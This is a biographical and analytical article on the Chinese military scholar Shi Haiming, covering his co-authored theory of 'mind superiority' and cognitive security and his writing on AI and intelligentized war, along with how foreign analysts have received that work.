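# Shi Haiming: career and writings of a Chinese military scholar of war and cognition

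## Academic post, research fields and publication record

Shi Haiming (石海明) is a scholar at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university with its main campus in Changsha, Hunan. He writes on science, technology and war, on military culture, and on what he and his colleague Zeng Huafeng (曾华锋) call national cognitive space security, by which they mean protecting a country's beliefs, values and public opinion from hostile influence. Foreign analysts cite him mainly for his 2014 book with Zeng on "mind superiority" (制脑权), the advantage in shaping how an adversary perceives, thinks and decides. In 2019 he and Jia Zhenzhen (贾珍珍) published a book on artificial intelligence and future war.

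Interest in Shi abroad stems from the later development of these ideas. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), now use the term "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to influence what an adversary's leaders, troops or public think. In *Cognitive Domain Operations*, a history of that term, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) credited Zeng and Shi together with coining "national cognitive security", the short form of their phrase. Other writers leave Shi out. *China and Cognitive Warfare*, an Indian brief by Darbey (2024), credits only Zeng with coining the term, in 2013. That is hard to accept because, by Beauchamp-Mustafaga's account, the pair first used the term in a 2011 article that lists Shi first. Zeng is listed first on the 2013 article that set out the concept in full. The order of names doesn't establish who had the idea, but Shi was plainly involved from the start.

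### A military university and its humanities scholars

NUDT is directly under the Central Military Commission, through which the Chinese Communist Party commands the PLA. The university descends from a military engineering academy that opened in 1953. It became the Changsha Institute of Technology in 1970 and took its present English name in 1978. It has roughly 15,700 students, including 6,800 postgraduates.

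In 2017 the commission reorganised the university. *国防科技大学校长调整* (席, 2026), a China Youth Daily article that draws on the university's own description, reports that the commission merged the old NUDT with the PLA's international relations institute, a defence information academy, a communications institute in Xi'an, an electronic engineering institute, a college of meteorology and oceanography, and a research institute from the commission's equipment department. The Chinese name was shortened from 国防科学技术大学 to 国防科技大学, while the English name stayed the same, so anyone checking Shi's affiliation in Chinese journals has to look for both Chinese names.

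Engineers lead the university. Lei Yongjun, who was appointed president according to 席, studies the structural integrity of solid rocket motors. His predecessor, Li Xiang, belongs to the information technology division of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. NUDT was the only military university in Project 985, a state programme for a small group of elite research universities.

Humanities and social science scholars at a military university like NUDT teach future officers and engineers the non-technical part of their education. They also study how new weapons and new media affect politics, law, morale and strategy. A good example of this research is *自主武器如何变革未来战争* (朱 and 龙, 2019), a long review of *Army of None*, the American analyst Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons. Zhu Qichao (朱启超) headed NUDT's institute for national security and military strategy at the time, and Long Kun (龙坤) was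 a master's student there. Both had helped translate the book into Chinese. They discuss whether such weapons would make a crisis harder to control, whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, who is responsible for an unlawful killing, and why arms control talks have moved so slowly. Shi studies similar questions.

Other NUDT researchers took a more technical approach to the human mind. Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes work at the university on subliminal messaging, including a 2013 article on using it to cultivate "core values" in soldiers. He also describes NUDT research on video manipulation in 2010 and 2011, and cites a December 2011 article that proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead an enemy's decision-makers. Shi's name is on neither article, but they suggest that he had colleagues at NUDT who were interested in the practical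 side of his subject.

### Posts and rank

The earliest dated description of Shi's job is in Tsuchiya's *ニューロ・セキュリティ* (2015), a Japanese comparison of Chinese and American thinking about neuroscience and war. Tsuchiya describes him as a lecturer at NUDT's research centre for defence technology and social development at the time of the 2014 book. Zeng was by then a professor and dean of the university's College of Humanities and Social Sciences (人文社会科学学院). Tsuchiya does not make clear whether the centre belonged to Zeng's college or reported directly to the university. Zeng was much more senior than Shi, which may be one reason later writers remember him but not Shi.

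China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*, a short English digest of Chinese commentary on military AI, lists Shi at a higher rank, as an associate professor at NUDT. It also lists him as vice director of the youth committee of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society that studies how commanders direct forces and the information systems they use. The digest is undated, but it refers to an AI road map and a three-year action plan, most likely the national AI plan of July 2017 and the industry plan that the government issued that December. If so, the digest dates from the very end of 2017 at the earliest, and Shi was promoted between early 2014 and the digest's appearance. The digest is the only source here for both the rank and the committee post.

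Shi's college after the 2017 merger is less certain. The author notes in the review by 朱 and 龙 show that by 2019 NUDT had a College of Liberal Arts and Sciences (文理学院) and a college for frontier interdisciplinary studies (前沿交叉学科学院), which housed the institute for national security and military strategy. Research on war and society could therefore have been based in at least two colleges, and no public source places Shi in either. The older name, College of Humanities and Social Sciences, can be used with confidence only for the years around 2014, and the evidence for it is stronger for Zeng than for Shi.

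The public record does not show where Shi took his degrees or in what discipline, when he joined NUDT, or whether he has become a full professor. It also gives no military rank, and he may not hold one, since PLA universities employ civilians as well as serving officers. Neither Tsuchiya nor China Policy connects him with an operational unit or a policy-making office. On this evidence he is an academic author, and any claim about his influence on the PLA has to rest on who read and cited him.

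### Three fields of research

In his work on science, technology and war, Shi studies how changes in the technology of fighting affect what fighting can achieve. For example, he and Zeng discussed the limits of what they call "physical war" in an interview on 27 March 2014 with People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. Tsuchiya summarises the interview at length. The term refers to war as armies now fight it, with weapons that depend mainly on physics. Shi and Zeng argue that this model is reaching its limits because, with nuclear weapons, a state that sets out to destroy its enemy may also destroy itself. War has also become far more expensive. By their figures, killing one enemy soldier cost $3,000 in Napoleon's day and $6 million in the 1991 Gulf War. Tsuchiya repeats these figures without a source or any adjustment for inflation, so they are better read as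 illustration than as measurement. Shi and Zeng conclude that strategists should look for a form of war that does not rely on physical destruction. The 2019 book extends this work on technology to artificial intelligence.

Military culture is the least sharply defined of his fields, and none of his main titles contains the phrase. It concerns how people form their picture of soldiers, weapons and past wars, and how that picture affects them. In an article of 19 February 2014 in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, Zeng and Shi pointed out that audiences abroad readily think of Hollywood when someone mentions film, of the NBA when someone mentions basketball, and of *Saving Private Ryan* when someone mentions American soldiers. They argued that such images influence foreign publics without their noticing and in time affect their judgement. In the March interview they criticised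 Chinese television dramas about the war against Japan for giving resistance fighters superhuman powers and so losing sight of how terrible the war was for ordinary people. The criticism of television is fair, but the claim that familiar images change people's judgement is much harder to establish, and Tsuchiya's summaries report no audience research to support it.

Shi became known abroad for his work on cognitive security. He asks how a state can defend "cognitive space", the realm of perception, understanding, belief and values in which people make decisions, when that space has no border for a government to watch. His 2013 article with Zeng proposes a national strategy for doing so. The journal that published it covers the theory of political work, the system through which the Party maintains loyalty and morale in the PLA, so the article was probably meant for readers in that field.

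### Publications

The main works that can be matched to Shi of NUDT are these:

| Date | Title and translation | Authors, in order | Journal or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 军事科技传播：视像、认知与战争 (The Communication of Military Technology: Visual Image, Cognition and War) | Shi Haiming, Zeng Huafeng | Journal of Changsha University of Science and Technology (Social Science) |
| May 2013 | 论国家认知空间安全战略 (On National Cognitive Space Security Strategy) | Zeng Huafeng, Shi Haiming | Theoretical Studies on PLA Political Work |
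| 31 December 2013 | 夺取未来战争"制脑权" (Seizing "Mind Superiority" in Future War) | Zeng Huafeng, Shi Haiming | PLA Daily |
| January 2014 | 制脑权：全球媒体时代的战争法则与国家安全战略 (Mind Superiority: Rules of Warfare and Strategy for National Security in an Age of Global Media), book | Zeng Huafeng, Shi Haiming | PLA Press or Academy of Military Science Press; sources differ |
| 19 February 2014 | 关注"制脑权"的较量 (Watching the Contest for "Mind Superiority") | Zeng Huafeng, Shi Haiming | PLA Daily |
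| 27 March 2014 | 聚焦国家安全新疆域 夺取未来战争制脑权 (Focusing on a New Frontier of National Security, Seizing Mind Superiority in Future War), interview | Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming as guests | People's Daily Online |
| 2019 | 人工智能颠覆未来战争 (Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Future Warfare), book | Shi Haiming, Jia Zhenzhen | People's Press, Beijing |

Beauchamp-Mustafaga gives the details of the 2011 and 2013 journal articles, and Tsuchiya gives those of the newspaper pieces and the interview. Four of the seven entries date from between 31 December 2013 and late March 2014, when the authors were presenting the book to a wider public. The gap between 2014 and 2019 probably reflects what foreign analysts chose to cite, since an academic promoted in roughly those years is likely to have published more than this.

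Sources disagree about who published the 2014 book. Tsuchiya's reference list has PLA Press (解放军出版社), while Beauchamp-Mustafaga names the press of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute for strategy and doctrine. Darbey also names the academy, but his brief came five years after Beauchamp-Mustafaga's article and covers the same material, so he may have followed him. A library catalogue record or the book's own copyright page would settle the question. The difference matters somewhat because readers could take the academy's imprint as a sign that the book was closer to official doctrine than a university author's work normally is.

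The list omits two other works that Tsuchiya mentions. He credits Zeng and Shi with a 2007 book whose title translates as *From Physical War to Psychological War*, but he names no publisher and leaves it out of his references, and no catalogue entry confirms that Shi was an author. He also mentions, without giving its title, a 2012 article by Zeng, Shi and others that cites *Mind Wars*, the American bioethicist Jonathan Moreno's book on brain science and the military. If the 2007 credit is right, Zeng and Shi were working together at least four years before the first article in the table appeared.

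In June 2014 PLA Daily printed an interview with Zeng alone under almost the same headline as the joint article of December 2013, so a citation that gives only the title and newspaper may refer to a text in which Shi had no part. Shi's name is also common in China, so a matching name is not enough to credit him with a work. The six entries from 2011 to 2014 can be tied to NUDT because Zeng is named alongside Shi. The 2019 book has no such link, and the case for attributing it to him rests on subject and timing. In the China Policy digest, Shi of NUDT comments on military AI, probably within a year or two of the book's publication.

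## The work with Zeng Huafeng on mind superiority

Zeng Huafeng, Shi's senior at NUDT, is the better known of the two, and later writers tend to credit him with the whole theory of mind superiority. Judging by the names on their publications, however, the two worked as partners until the spring of 2014, and Zeng developed the theory alone and with others only after that.

### From doubts about conventional war to the 2014 book

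Tsuchiya's *Neuro Security* (2015), the Japanese article cited here by its English title, gives the fullest summary of their thinking in a language other than Chinese. He traces the theory to the 2007 book on physical and psychological war, where the authors faulted "physical war" because its cost is rising, its targets change too easily, and the space in which it can operate is limited.

Zeng and Shi saw the beginnings of an alternative in American campaigns. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military held more than 70 press conferences and released footage of guided bombs hitting buildings, which stunned viewers around the world. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it paraded its weapons and held exercises to frighten the Iraqis, then fired more than 300 cruise missiles to break their will to resist. Zeng and Shi concluded that recent high-technology wars have clearer political and psychological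 aims than earlier ones, and that commanders now strictly limit force to serve those aims.

The July 2011 article, with Shi as first author, connected war with media through the visual images of military technology. Beauchamp-Mustafaga did not summarise its argument, so it is hard to tell how much of the later theory Shi had worked out by then. The May 2013 article, with Zeng as first author, turned to national strategy.

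The 2014 book covered attack as well as defence. In it, Zeng and Shi argue that the cognitive domain is old, because psychological warfare has always taken place there, but also young, because the major militaries have only recently begun to treat it as a domain in its own right. They cite American ideas such as strategic communication and public diplomacy, and Russian ones such as media warfare, as evidence of this new interest.

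The book's publisher was most likely PLA Press. *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga 2023), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites the book by page and lists PLA Press as the publisher instead of the Academy of Military Science. Darbey's brief is not independent evidence that the academy published it, because he cites the 2019 article. No catalogue record has yet confirmed the change, but there is now little reason to treat the book as a statement of the academy's views.

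### What the theory claims

Zeng and Shi divide the battlefield of "informatized" war, meaning war shaped by information networks, into natural space (land, sea, air and outer space), technological space (the internet) and cognitive space (people's minds). The fuller definition of cognitive space that foreign analysts usually quote comes from an October 2017 PLA Daily article by Zhu Xueling and Zeng, not from Shi. Part of its wording is older, as a nearly identical phrase about an invisible space of emotions, will, beliefs and values appears in Zeng's solo interview of June 2014, cited by Naganuma (2025) in *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a study from Japan's defence research institute.

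Much of the idea also comes from American doctrine. Zhu and Zeng list leadership, morale, cohesion, training, experience, situational awareness and public opinion among the contents of cognitive space. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had published almost the same list in 2006. But Naganuma points out that a Pentagon paper of 2005 limited the cognitive domain to the minds of combatants and assigned culture, values and beliefs to a separate "social domain". Zhu and Zeng combined the two domains into one space, which extended a theory about commanders' decisions to entire societies.

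Zeng and Shi argue that cognitive space has no border like that of a country's airspace, so global media can reach it easily. The weapon is what they call mental information, meaning ideas and feelings that travel through language, culture and media. A state can't easily control such information on the internet, or even tell whether it is useful or harmful. Whoever runs the media can choose what image an audience receives. In their account, the Korean and Vietnam wars stopped because no country can supply an army for ever, but a struggle over ideology can continue through decades of formal peace.

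Analysts often quote four tactics for gaining mind superiority. Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits them to Zeng's June 2014 interview, which unfairly leaves out Shi. Tsuchiya's summary of the People's Daily Online interview of 27 March, in which Zeng and Shi both took part, already includes all four. The book probably does too, since the two men were explaining its ideas in that interview, but neither analyst gives a page number.

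The tactics are to manipulate perception, distort a people's historical memory, change how its elites think and attack its national symbols. To manipulate perception, Zeng and Shi borrow a list of propaganda devices from the American futurist Alvin Toffler, including accusing the enemy of atrocities and demonizing it. They believe that people who lose their shared history become open to foreign values. They focus on elites because the public tends to follow them, and they blame Soviet economists who promoted market ideas in the press for turning their country against its own system. Symbols such as monuments, heroes, ceremonies and national dress hold a society together, so mocking them can weaken its sense of identity. Zeng and Shi therefore welcomed China's new memorial day for the Nanjing massacre.

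These examples are weak evidence because Zeng and Shi start from an outcome, such as the fall of Ukraine's government in 2014, and infer that Western manipulation caused it. To show that it did, they would need to compare these cases with others in which foreign persuasion failed or governments fell without it, and Tsuchiya reports no such comparison.

In their theory, victory means making an opponent give way without a battle, an ideal they take from ancient Chinese strategists. Tsuchiya compares mind superiority to command of the sea or the air, in that it is an advantage large enough for a side to operate without serious interference. But nobody can test for command of a population's mind as clearly as a navy can test for command of the sea by checking whether its convoys arrive. Zhu and Zeng went further in 2017, writing of leading a country to abandon its own social system and path of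 development. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finds that this goes beyond the aims of traditional Chinese texts on psychological warfare, and suggests that Zeng may be "somewhat bombastic".

On defence, Darbey lists five measures that he attributes to Zeng:

- hold firm to the Party's ideals and ideological position;
- guard against "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own;
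- preserve a Chinese cultural identity in the encounter with the West;
- take part in the global governance of cyberspace and build up network security;
- organise research into cognitive defence and the technologies it needs.

Shi contributed to several of these. In the March interview, he and Zeng had already called for a stronger Chinese culture that still learns from others, a Chinese role in governing the internet, and attention to technologies such as brain-computer interfaces, which they illustrated with the film *Avatar*. They wanted to protect the Party's political system as much as the individual citizen's judgement. Their defence therefore includes control over what citizens read and watch, and is not the same as protection against false information.

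### The fear of American influence

The theory draws on Zeng and Shi's interpretation of how the Soviet Union ended. In the book's opening pages, they write that the United States "carefully planned, arranged, and launched" a "quiet war" against Soviet cognitive space. They say that long manipulation of ideology left the Soviet people confused and in "deep nihilism". In the passages Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes, they do not separate the effect of American persuasion from that of the Soviet Union's own economic and political failures.

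They thought China faced the same danger. In the interview they described American visitor programmes, Fulbright exchanges and foundation grants for Chinese students as channels for Western values, and complained of an American "cultural hegemony" that reached from film to the management of the internet. Many Chinese officers shared the concern. They had watched the "color revolutions", the protest movements that brought down governments in several former Soviet republics, followed by the 2009 protests in Iran and the Arab Spring, in which demonstrators used social media. A 2015 strategy textbook from the PLA's National Defense University accused unnamed countries of using Twitter and Facebook to start such revolutions.

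The PLA also worried about its own soldiers. Tsuchiya cites a PLA Daily article of April 2014 whose author warned that hostile forces would use WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, to tell troops that the army should serve the state and not the Party. Tsuchiya objects that the concept of mind superiority blames China's problems on the West, especially the United States. This objection is strong because a theory that attributes discontent to foreign manipulation gives officials little reason to ask whether citizens have grievances of their own. Tsuchiya also observes that Zeng and Shi were applying domestic methods of political work to other countries, and that China could do abroad what they accuse the United States of doing.

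### Who had the ideas first

Disputes over credit are confusing because they involve several terms with different histories. Zeng and Shi have the best claim to having coined "national cognitive security", since neither Beauchamp-Mustafaga nor Darbey cites a use earlier than Zeng and Shi's 2011 article. But they did not coin the word 制脑权. Tsuchiya found it as the title of a 2000 book by Zheng Youlin, where it referred to control over financial markets.

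The military idea of a cognitive domain is older still. The Pentagon described it in a 2001 report to Congress on network-centric warfare, and Naganuma cites a PLA Daily article of August 2003 on the cognitive domain of informatized war. *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (*Small Wars Journal*, 2025) credits the PLA with introducing cognitive warfare "over a decade ago", but this is wrong at least about the phrase, since American writers were using "cognitive war" by the late 1990s. Tsuchiya also believes that Jonathan Moreno's *Mind Wars* strongly influenced Zeng and Shi, because they cited it in 2012.

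Shi and Zeng probably did not coin "cognitive domain operations". Lu Jixuan, a researcher at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute, used the term in the subtitle of a 2012 book, although Naganuma dates its first use in the PLA to about 2015. In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga had not been able to see Lu's book and mentioned it only in a note. In his 2023 report he wrote that Lu apparently coined "the concept" and that Zeng and others borrowed from Lu, but he does not explain which concept he means or what they borrowed. Lu's book can't be the source of a term that Shi and Zeng had used in July 2011, but it could well have influenced what they wrote in 2013 and 2014.

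Beauchamp-Mustafaga also called Zeng and Shi the first in the PLA to show a wide audience how the internet could sway a nation's opinion. His own notes make this doubtful, because they cite an August 2009 article in China Defense News, a military newspaper, on "cyber subversion" and the Iranian protests. It is safer to say that Zeng and Shi popularised the subject. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that PLA authors cite their book more often than Lu's, and in 2023 he described their work as the first popular theoretical research on the cognitive domain.

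### Reception in China and abroad

PLA writers took up the vocabulary quickly. In April 2015 Lan Zhouda and Ma Jianguang used mind superiority to explain the color revolutions, and a month later Li Donghang wrote in PLA Daily that China was already in a war for it. By 2019 the topic of cognitive domain operations had spread far enough that Beauchamp-Mustafaga could list authors at the PLA's main psychological warfare unit, Base 311, at the Rocket Force's engineering university and at the Army Command College, though they did not necessarily cite Shi.

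The most prominent later use of the term came from Guo Yunfei, then president of the information engineering university of the PLA's Strategic Support Force. In June 2020 he wrote in PLA Daily that cognitive domain operations had entered an era of struggle for mind superiority. Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, republished the article, according to Chinascope's English translation, *PLA: Cognitive Warfare Has Entered the Era of Combat for Brain Control*. Guo used the term more narrowly than Zeng and Shi, who were concerned with whole nations. He was interested in using brain science and artificial intelligence to affect individuals, often on the battlefield. He shared their view that this was an extension of psychological warfare, but he left out their ideological argument and shared little of the rest of their programme.

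Official doctrine moved more slowly. A 2006 PLA textbook on campaigns mentions the cognitive domain once, and China's 2019 defence white paper does not mention it. The 2020 edition of the National Defense University's strategy textbook lists the cognitive domain among those that joint operations should coordinate. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who finished his research in December 2021, found no authoritative Chinese text that formally defined cognitive domain operations. He could not tell whether the theorists represented mainstream PLA opinion or were outsiders competing for money.

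Official interest has grown since then. In October 2022 Xi Jinping called for more combat capability in new domains, and a PLA Daily author explained that these included the cognitive domain. A year later the leadership of China's state broadcaster told staff to get better at winning "cognitive war", which Naganuma describes as a rare public use of the phrase by a Party or government body. Neither he nor Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces these decisions to Zeng and Shi. Their work helped make the subject familiar, but there is no evidence that it influenced policy beyond that.

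Recent studies describe cognitive domain operations in terms close to the 2014 theory. Naganuma concludes from PLA Daily articles, published mainly since 2019, that the PLA uses the term for a contest over thought in both peace and war. Its forces would select and process information to affect judgement, change perceptions and turn events in China's favour. Their targets would range from heads of government to ordinary citizens. The aim is to win with little or no fighting. The means have changed more than the aims. 陈, 李 and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution and development trends of cognitive domain operations*, trace these operations from ancient stratagem through mass-media propaganda to algorithms on social platforms, and treat algorithms as the main form today. Landoni (2026), in *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited*, emphasises the PLA's interest in the brain as a biological organ,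 which is closer to Guo than to the joint book.

Shi is now largely absent from this discussion. Naganuma calls Zeng famous for his work on mind superiority and does not mention a co-author. *Китайская модель когнитивной безопасности* (Denisov, 2026), a Russian article on China's model of cognitive security, cites Guo but neither Zeng nor Shi. *Cognitive Warfare* (Cheatham, Geyer and colleagues, 2025), an American military article, opens with a quotation from He Fuchu, a vice president of the Academy of Military Science, who predicted that the brain would become a new combat space. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2019 article does mention Shi, and a Taiwanese defence ministry journal published a Chinese translation of it in January 2020.

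The best documented case of such operations in these studies surrounded the visit to Taiwan in August 2022 of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 272 items of disputed information from the Chinese side between 1 August and midday on 8 August. It classed 130 of them as attempts to lower military and civilian morale, 91 as attempts to create an expectation of unification by force, and 51 as attacks on the government's authority. Naganuma reasonably takes this as a sign that the PLA has moved from theory to practice. But the figures come from one party to the dispute, and they count only what China sent out, so they don't show whether it changed what people in Taiwan believed. Naganuma adds that differences between mainland and Taiwanese usage revealed where some of the material came from, and that generative AI may help China to overcome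 this weakness.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga doubts that most of the newer techniques would change China's strategic behaviour much, even if the PLA managed to build them. He worries more that Chinese leaders will believe they can predict or steer an opponent's decisions, and take risks in a crisis as a result.

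## Writings on artificial intelligence and future war

Shi's later work is about artificial intelligence, and much less of it is known abroad than of his work with Zeng. The public record contains only one book, written with Jia Zhenzhen, and one brief comment that survives only in an English paraphrase. Both are part of a debate among PLA writers about "intelligentized war" (智能化战争), a form of war shaped by AI that they expect to follow informatized war.

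### From informatized to intelligentized war

Chinese writers commonly define intelligentized war as war that relies mainly on AI technologies and methods. *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (Hsieh Yu-lin, 2020), an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, lists in order the five generations of war that the PLA recognises: war with blades and other cold weapons, war with firearms, mechanized war, informatized war and intelligentized war. Hsieh judged that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and testing intelligentized war.

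Intelligentized war differs from informatized war mainly in that machines help interpret information instead of only carrying it quickly to people. Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, drew this distinction for technology in general in a PLA Daily interview, *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* (Li Jiaqi, Li Long and Cheng Xue, 2026). He said older systems could only store and transmit data, so weather researchers had to analyse it by hand and took a very long time over each forecast. AI systems can perceive, decide and act without waiting for a person at each step. His example exaggerates the contrast, because computers were already calculating weather forecasts in the 1950s.

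For an army, this matters most in command. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, finds that PLA writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and human officers each making up for what the other lacks. They think the change could be revolutionary if AI develops far enough. According to China Policy, Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, listed the same feature and two more: combat between interlinked systems of forces, and intelligent weapons as a major part of armies. Combat between systems is the least distinctive of the three, since PLA writers had already described informatized war that way.

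PLA interest in AI grew quickly in the mid-2010s. Chinese officers followed the American "Third Offset Strategy", a Pentagon effort to stay ahead of rivals such as China with AI and other new technologies. In 2016 the journal China Military Science published a summary of a workshop on the computer program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and what it meant for military command. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) note in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, a comparison of Chinese and Russian thinking, that China foresaw a shift towards intelligentization in both its 2015 and 2019 defence white papers. The subject of Shi's AI book therefore had official recognition in the year the book came out, while mind superiority still did not.

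However, the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized war and keeps the definition deliberately vague, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, the American analyst Elsa Kania (2021) also found that PLA writers use the term in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways.

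Official planning also combines the generations. China's 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, told the armed forces to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), likewise presents integration as the key to the PLA's goals. For more detail, foreign analysts have to read the thousands of commentaries and articles that Chinese strategists and defence academics publish. Shi is one of many such authors, and his views can't be taken as the PLA's.

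### The 2019 book with Jia Zhenzhen

People's Press, a state publisher of political books, released *Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Future Warfare*. No publisher's description, table of contents, extract or review has been found, so it is unknown what the book covers, what it argues, or whether it deals with human control, risk or ethics.

The book could be an enthusiastic survey of new weapons or a warning about them, and its title gives little indication of which. "Disrupt" (颠覆) was already a common word in Chinese writing on military AI. Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, had used it in March 2016 in the headline of an article on how AI would change the rules of the game.

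The only mentions of Jia found so far are the citations in Kania's study, which give no post, rank or field. Jia could be a colleague or former student of Shi's, but that is a guess. It is also unclear how the two divided the writing.

Kania writes in a note that the range of books and textbooks on the topic illustrates the PLA's interest in it. Her two examples are Shi and Jia's book and Wu Mingxi's *Intelligent Wars*, which National Defense Industry Press published in 2020. She does not describe either book's argument in the note. She treats Shi and Jia's book as part of a wider body of PLA writing, but her note is not evidence that the PLA adopted any of the book's ideas.

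In the note, Kania cites the book as evidence of the PLA's interest, which implies that she took at least one of its authors for a PLA writer. This makes it somewhat more likely that the first author is Shi of NUDT, though Kania gives no affiliation for either author.

Shi seems to have joined a discussion of AI already under way at his university, NUDT, where others were publishing on the subject before 2019. In January 2017, Zhu Qichao, who later reviewed *Army of None*, wrote in PLA Daily with Wang Jingling and Li Daguang that AI was opening the door to intelligentized war. People's Daily had reported in December 2015 that the NUDT researcher Liu Zhong was working on an "external brain" for command and control.

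### Shi's comment on military AI

China Policy attributes only two sentences to Shi. In the first, he expects AI to dominate the drive to make the military "smart". "Smart" is probably a translation of 智能化, usually rendered "intelligentized", since the official English text of the 2015 white paper also used "smart" for it. In the second, he describes AI as a cluster of technologies that will upgrade the entire military chain. The digest paraphrases him and does not name the article or interview it used.

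If AI is a cluster of technologies, an army can't acquire it as it would a new missile. Programs that recognise vehicles in photographs, plan supply routes or steer drones will improve at different speeds and serve different units. The paraphrase is too short to show what Shi meant by the "military chain". He may have meant the steps in an operation, from finding a target to attacking it, or everything an army does, including research, procurement and training. The second meaning would make his claim much broader.

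A quick reader of the digest could easily credit Shi with views that belong to others. It was an unnamed expert in Study Times who predicted profound changes in the theory, conduct and organisation of war, and who urged China to "overtake on the bend". The image comes from motor racing, where a driver can pass a rival by taking a corner more sharply. Liu Guozhi, the general who then headed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, had used it of military AI in October 2017, so it was already in official circulation. Study Times also made the digest's policy recommendations, which include:

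- better regulation, with road maps and timetables for development;
- recruitment of specialists, new research projects and innovation bases;
- military training that has AI at its centre;
- AI standards that apply to both civilian and military uses.

Another sentence in the digest seems to connect AI with Shi's earlier work by stating that military progress also requires a different mindset, a new arrangement of cognitive abilities and new ideas about how people interact with machines. But that sentence comes from China Military Online, the PLA's news website, and neither of the sentences attributed to Shi mentions cognition. No signed article by him on military AI has turned up in PLA Daily, Study Times or Guangming Daily from 2026 or earlier, although one may exist.

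There is therefore no known text in which Shi links AI to mind superiority. The closest he comes is an interest, shared with Zeng, in brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain to a machine and need not involve AI. Guo Yunfei made the link in 2020. The subject would have suited Shi, and he may have made the link too, in the 2019 book or elsewhere.

### Human and machine judgement in 2026

By 2026, writers in PLA Daily routinely expected AI to reach every part of military activity. The newspaper's *浅析AI赋能机理* (3 November 2026) describes AI as supporting every step of an operation and changing how armies win. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu, 2026) reports that a commentary published in the newspaper earlier that year called AI-driven warfare a "turning point". The commentary described the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as the first in which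 AI had been part of the whole cycle of operations. These phrases resemble Shi's "entire military chain", but they are too general to suggest that anyone took them from him.

In a much more detailed PLA Daily article of 24 November 2026, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) describe how commanders and machines would share the work of understanding a battle. In what they call traditional war, reports travelled up the chain of command to a commander, who judged them largely from experience. A staff could help, but judgement became less accurate when there was more information than a human brain could process.

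Zhang and Meng propose giving the quantitative work to machines and the qualitative work to people. Algorithms would compare electronic, network and other data in seconds or even milliseconds. They might, for example, analyse a large volume of communications to identify how an enemy characteristically directs his forces. Commanders could then concentrate on strategy, weighing values and creative thinking.

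Individual soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command posts would also each assess the threats around them and share what they found, so understanding would no longer be concentrated at headquarters. If an enemy destroyed a command post, the others could maintain a basic picture of the battle. Commanders could also consult a database of past wars, exercises and other operations, so they would no longer depend on one officer's memory for experience. But the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so most of its own recent records would have to come from exercises.

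Zhang and Meng argue that commanders would also make decisions differently, because in a fast battle the best plan may change before anyone can find it. The system should therefore list possible plans, estimate the chances and drawbacks of each, and help the commander choose one that is good enough and adaptable. It would also estimate how likely the enemy was to take each possible course of action, rather than make a single prediction, and the commander would distribute forces accordingly.

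Zhang and Meng are less convincing on how such a system could fail. A modern force collects too much data, so they want algorithms to check its reliability and remove the "noise". But an unusual report that looks like noise may be the first sign of a surprise attack, and an enemy who understands the filter could try to hide in what it discards. They do not discuss this kind of deception. They also welcome cases in which the machine's output contradicts a commander's intuition or includes a plan he had not considered, since these can produce new ideas. They do not explain whether the commander should follow the machine's recommendation if he still disagrees with it, or how he could check its reasoning in the time available.

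Shi's comment fits this article but is much less specific. He predicted that AI would affect the whole chain, while Zhang and Meng explain how it might work in one part, the judgement of commanders. Nothing attributed to Shi mentions shared judgement. The idea is older than his book, since Lu Zhisheng wrote in PLA Daily in October 2018 that human-machine cooperation was the typical style of intelligentized operations. One could reasonably expect a 2019 book on AI and war to discuss the idea, but that is not enough to say that Shi's did.

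The article also does not continue Shi's work on cognition, even though the word is in its title. Zeng and Shi used "cognition" to mean a society's beliefs and values, but Zhang and Meng use it to mean the way an armed force understands a battlefield. They do not mention Shi.

On 11 March 2026, in a statement published as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, China's defence ministry (2026) insisted that humans must stay in charge of military AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting AI influence decisions about war too much and against giving algorithms power over life and death. He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about American operations against Venezuela and Iran, so his answer was partly a criticism of the United States. The arrangement Zhang and Meng propose would formally meet his standard, because a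 commander still makes the important judgements, but a commander with only seconds to consider an analysis he can't check may have little real control.

No statement by Shi on this question has turned up, and there is no record of whether he shared the concerns about autonomous weapons that his colleagues Zhu Qichao and Long Kun raised the year his book appeared.
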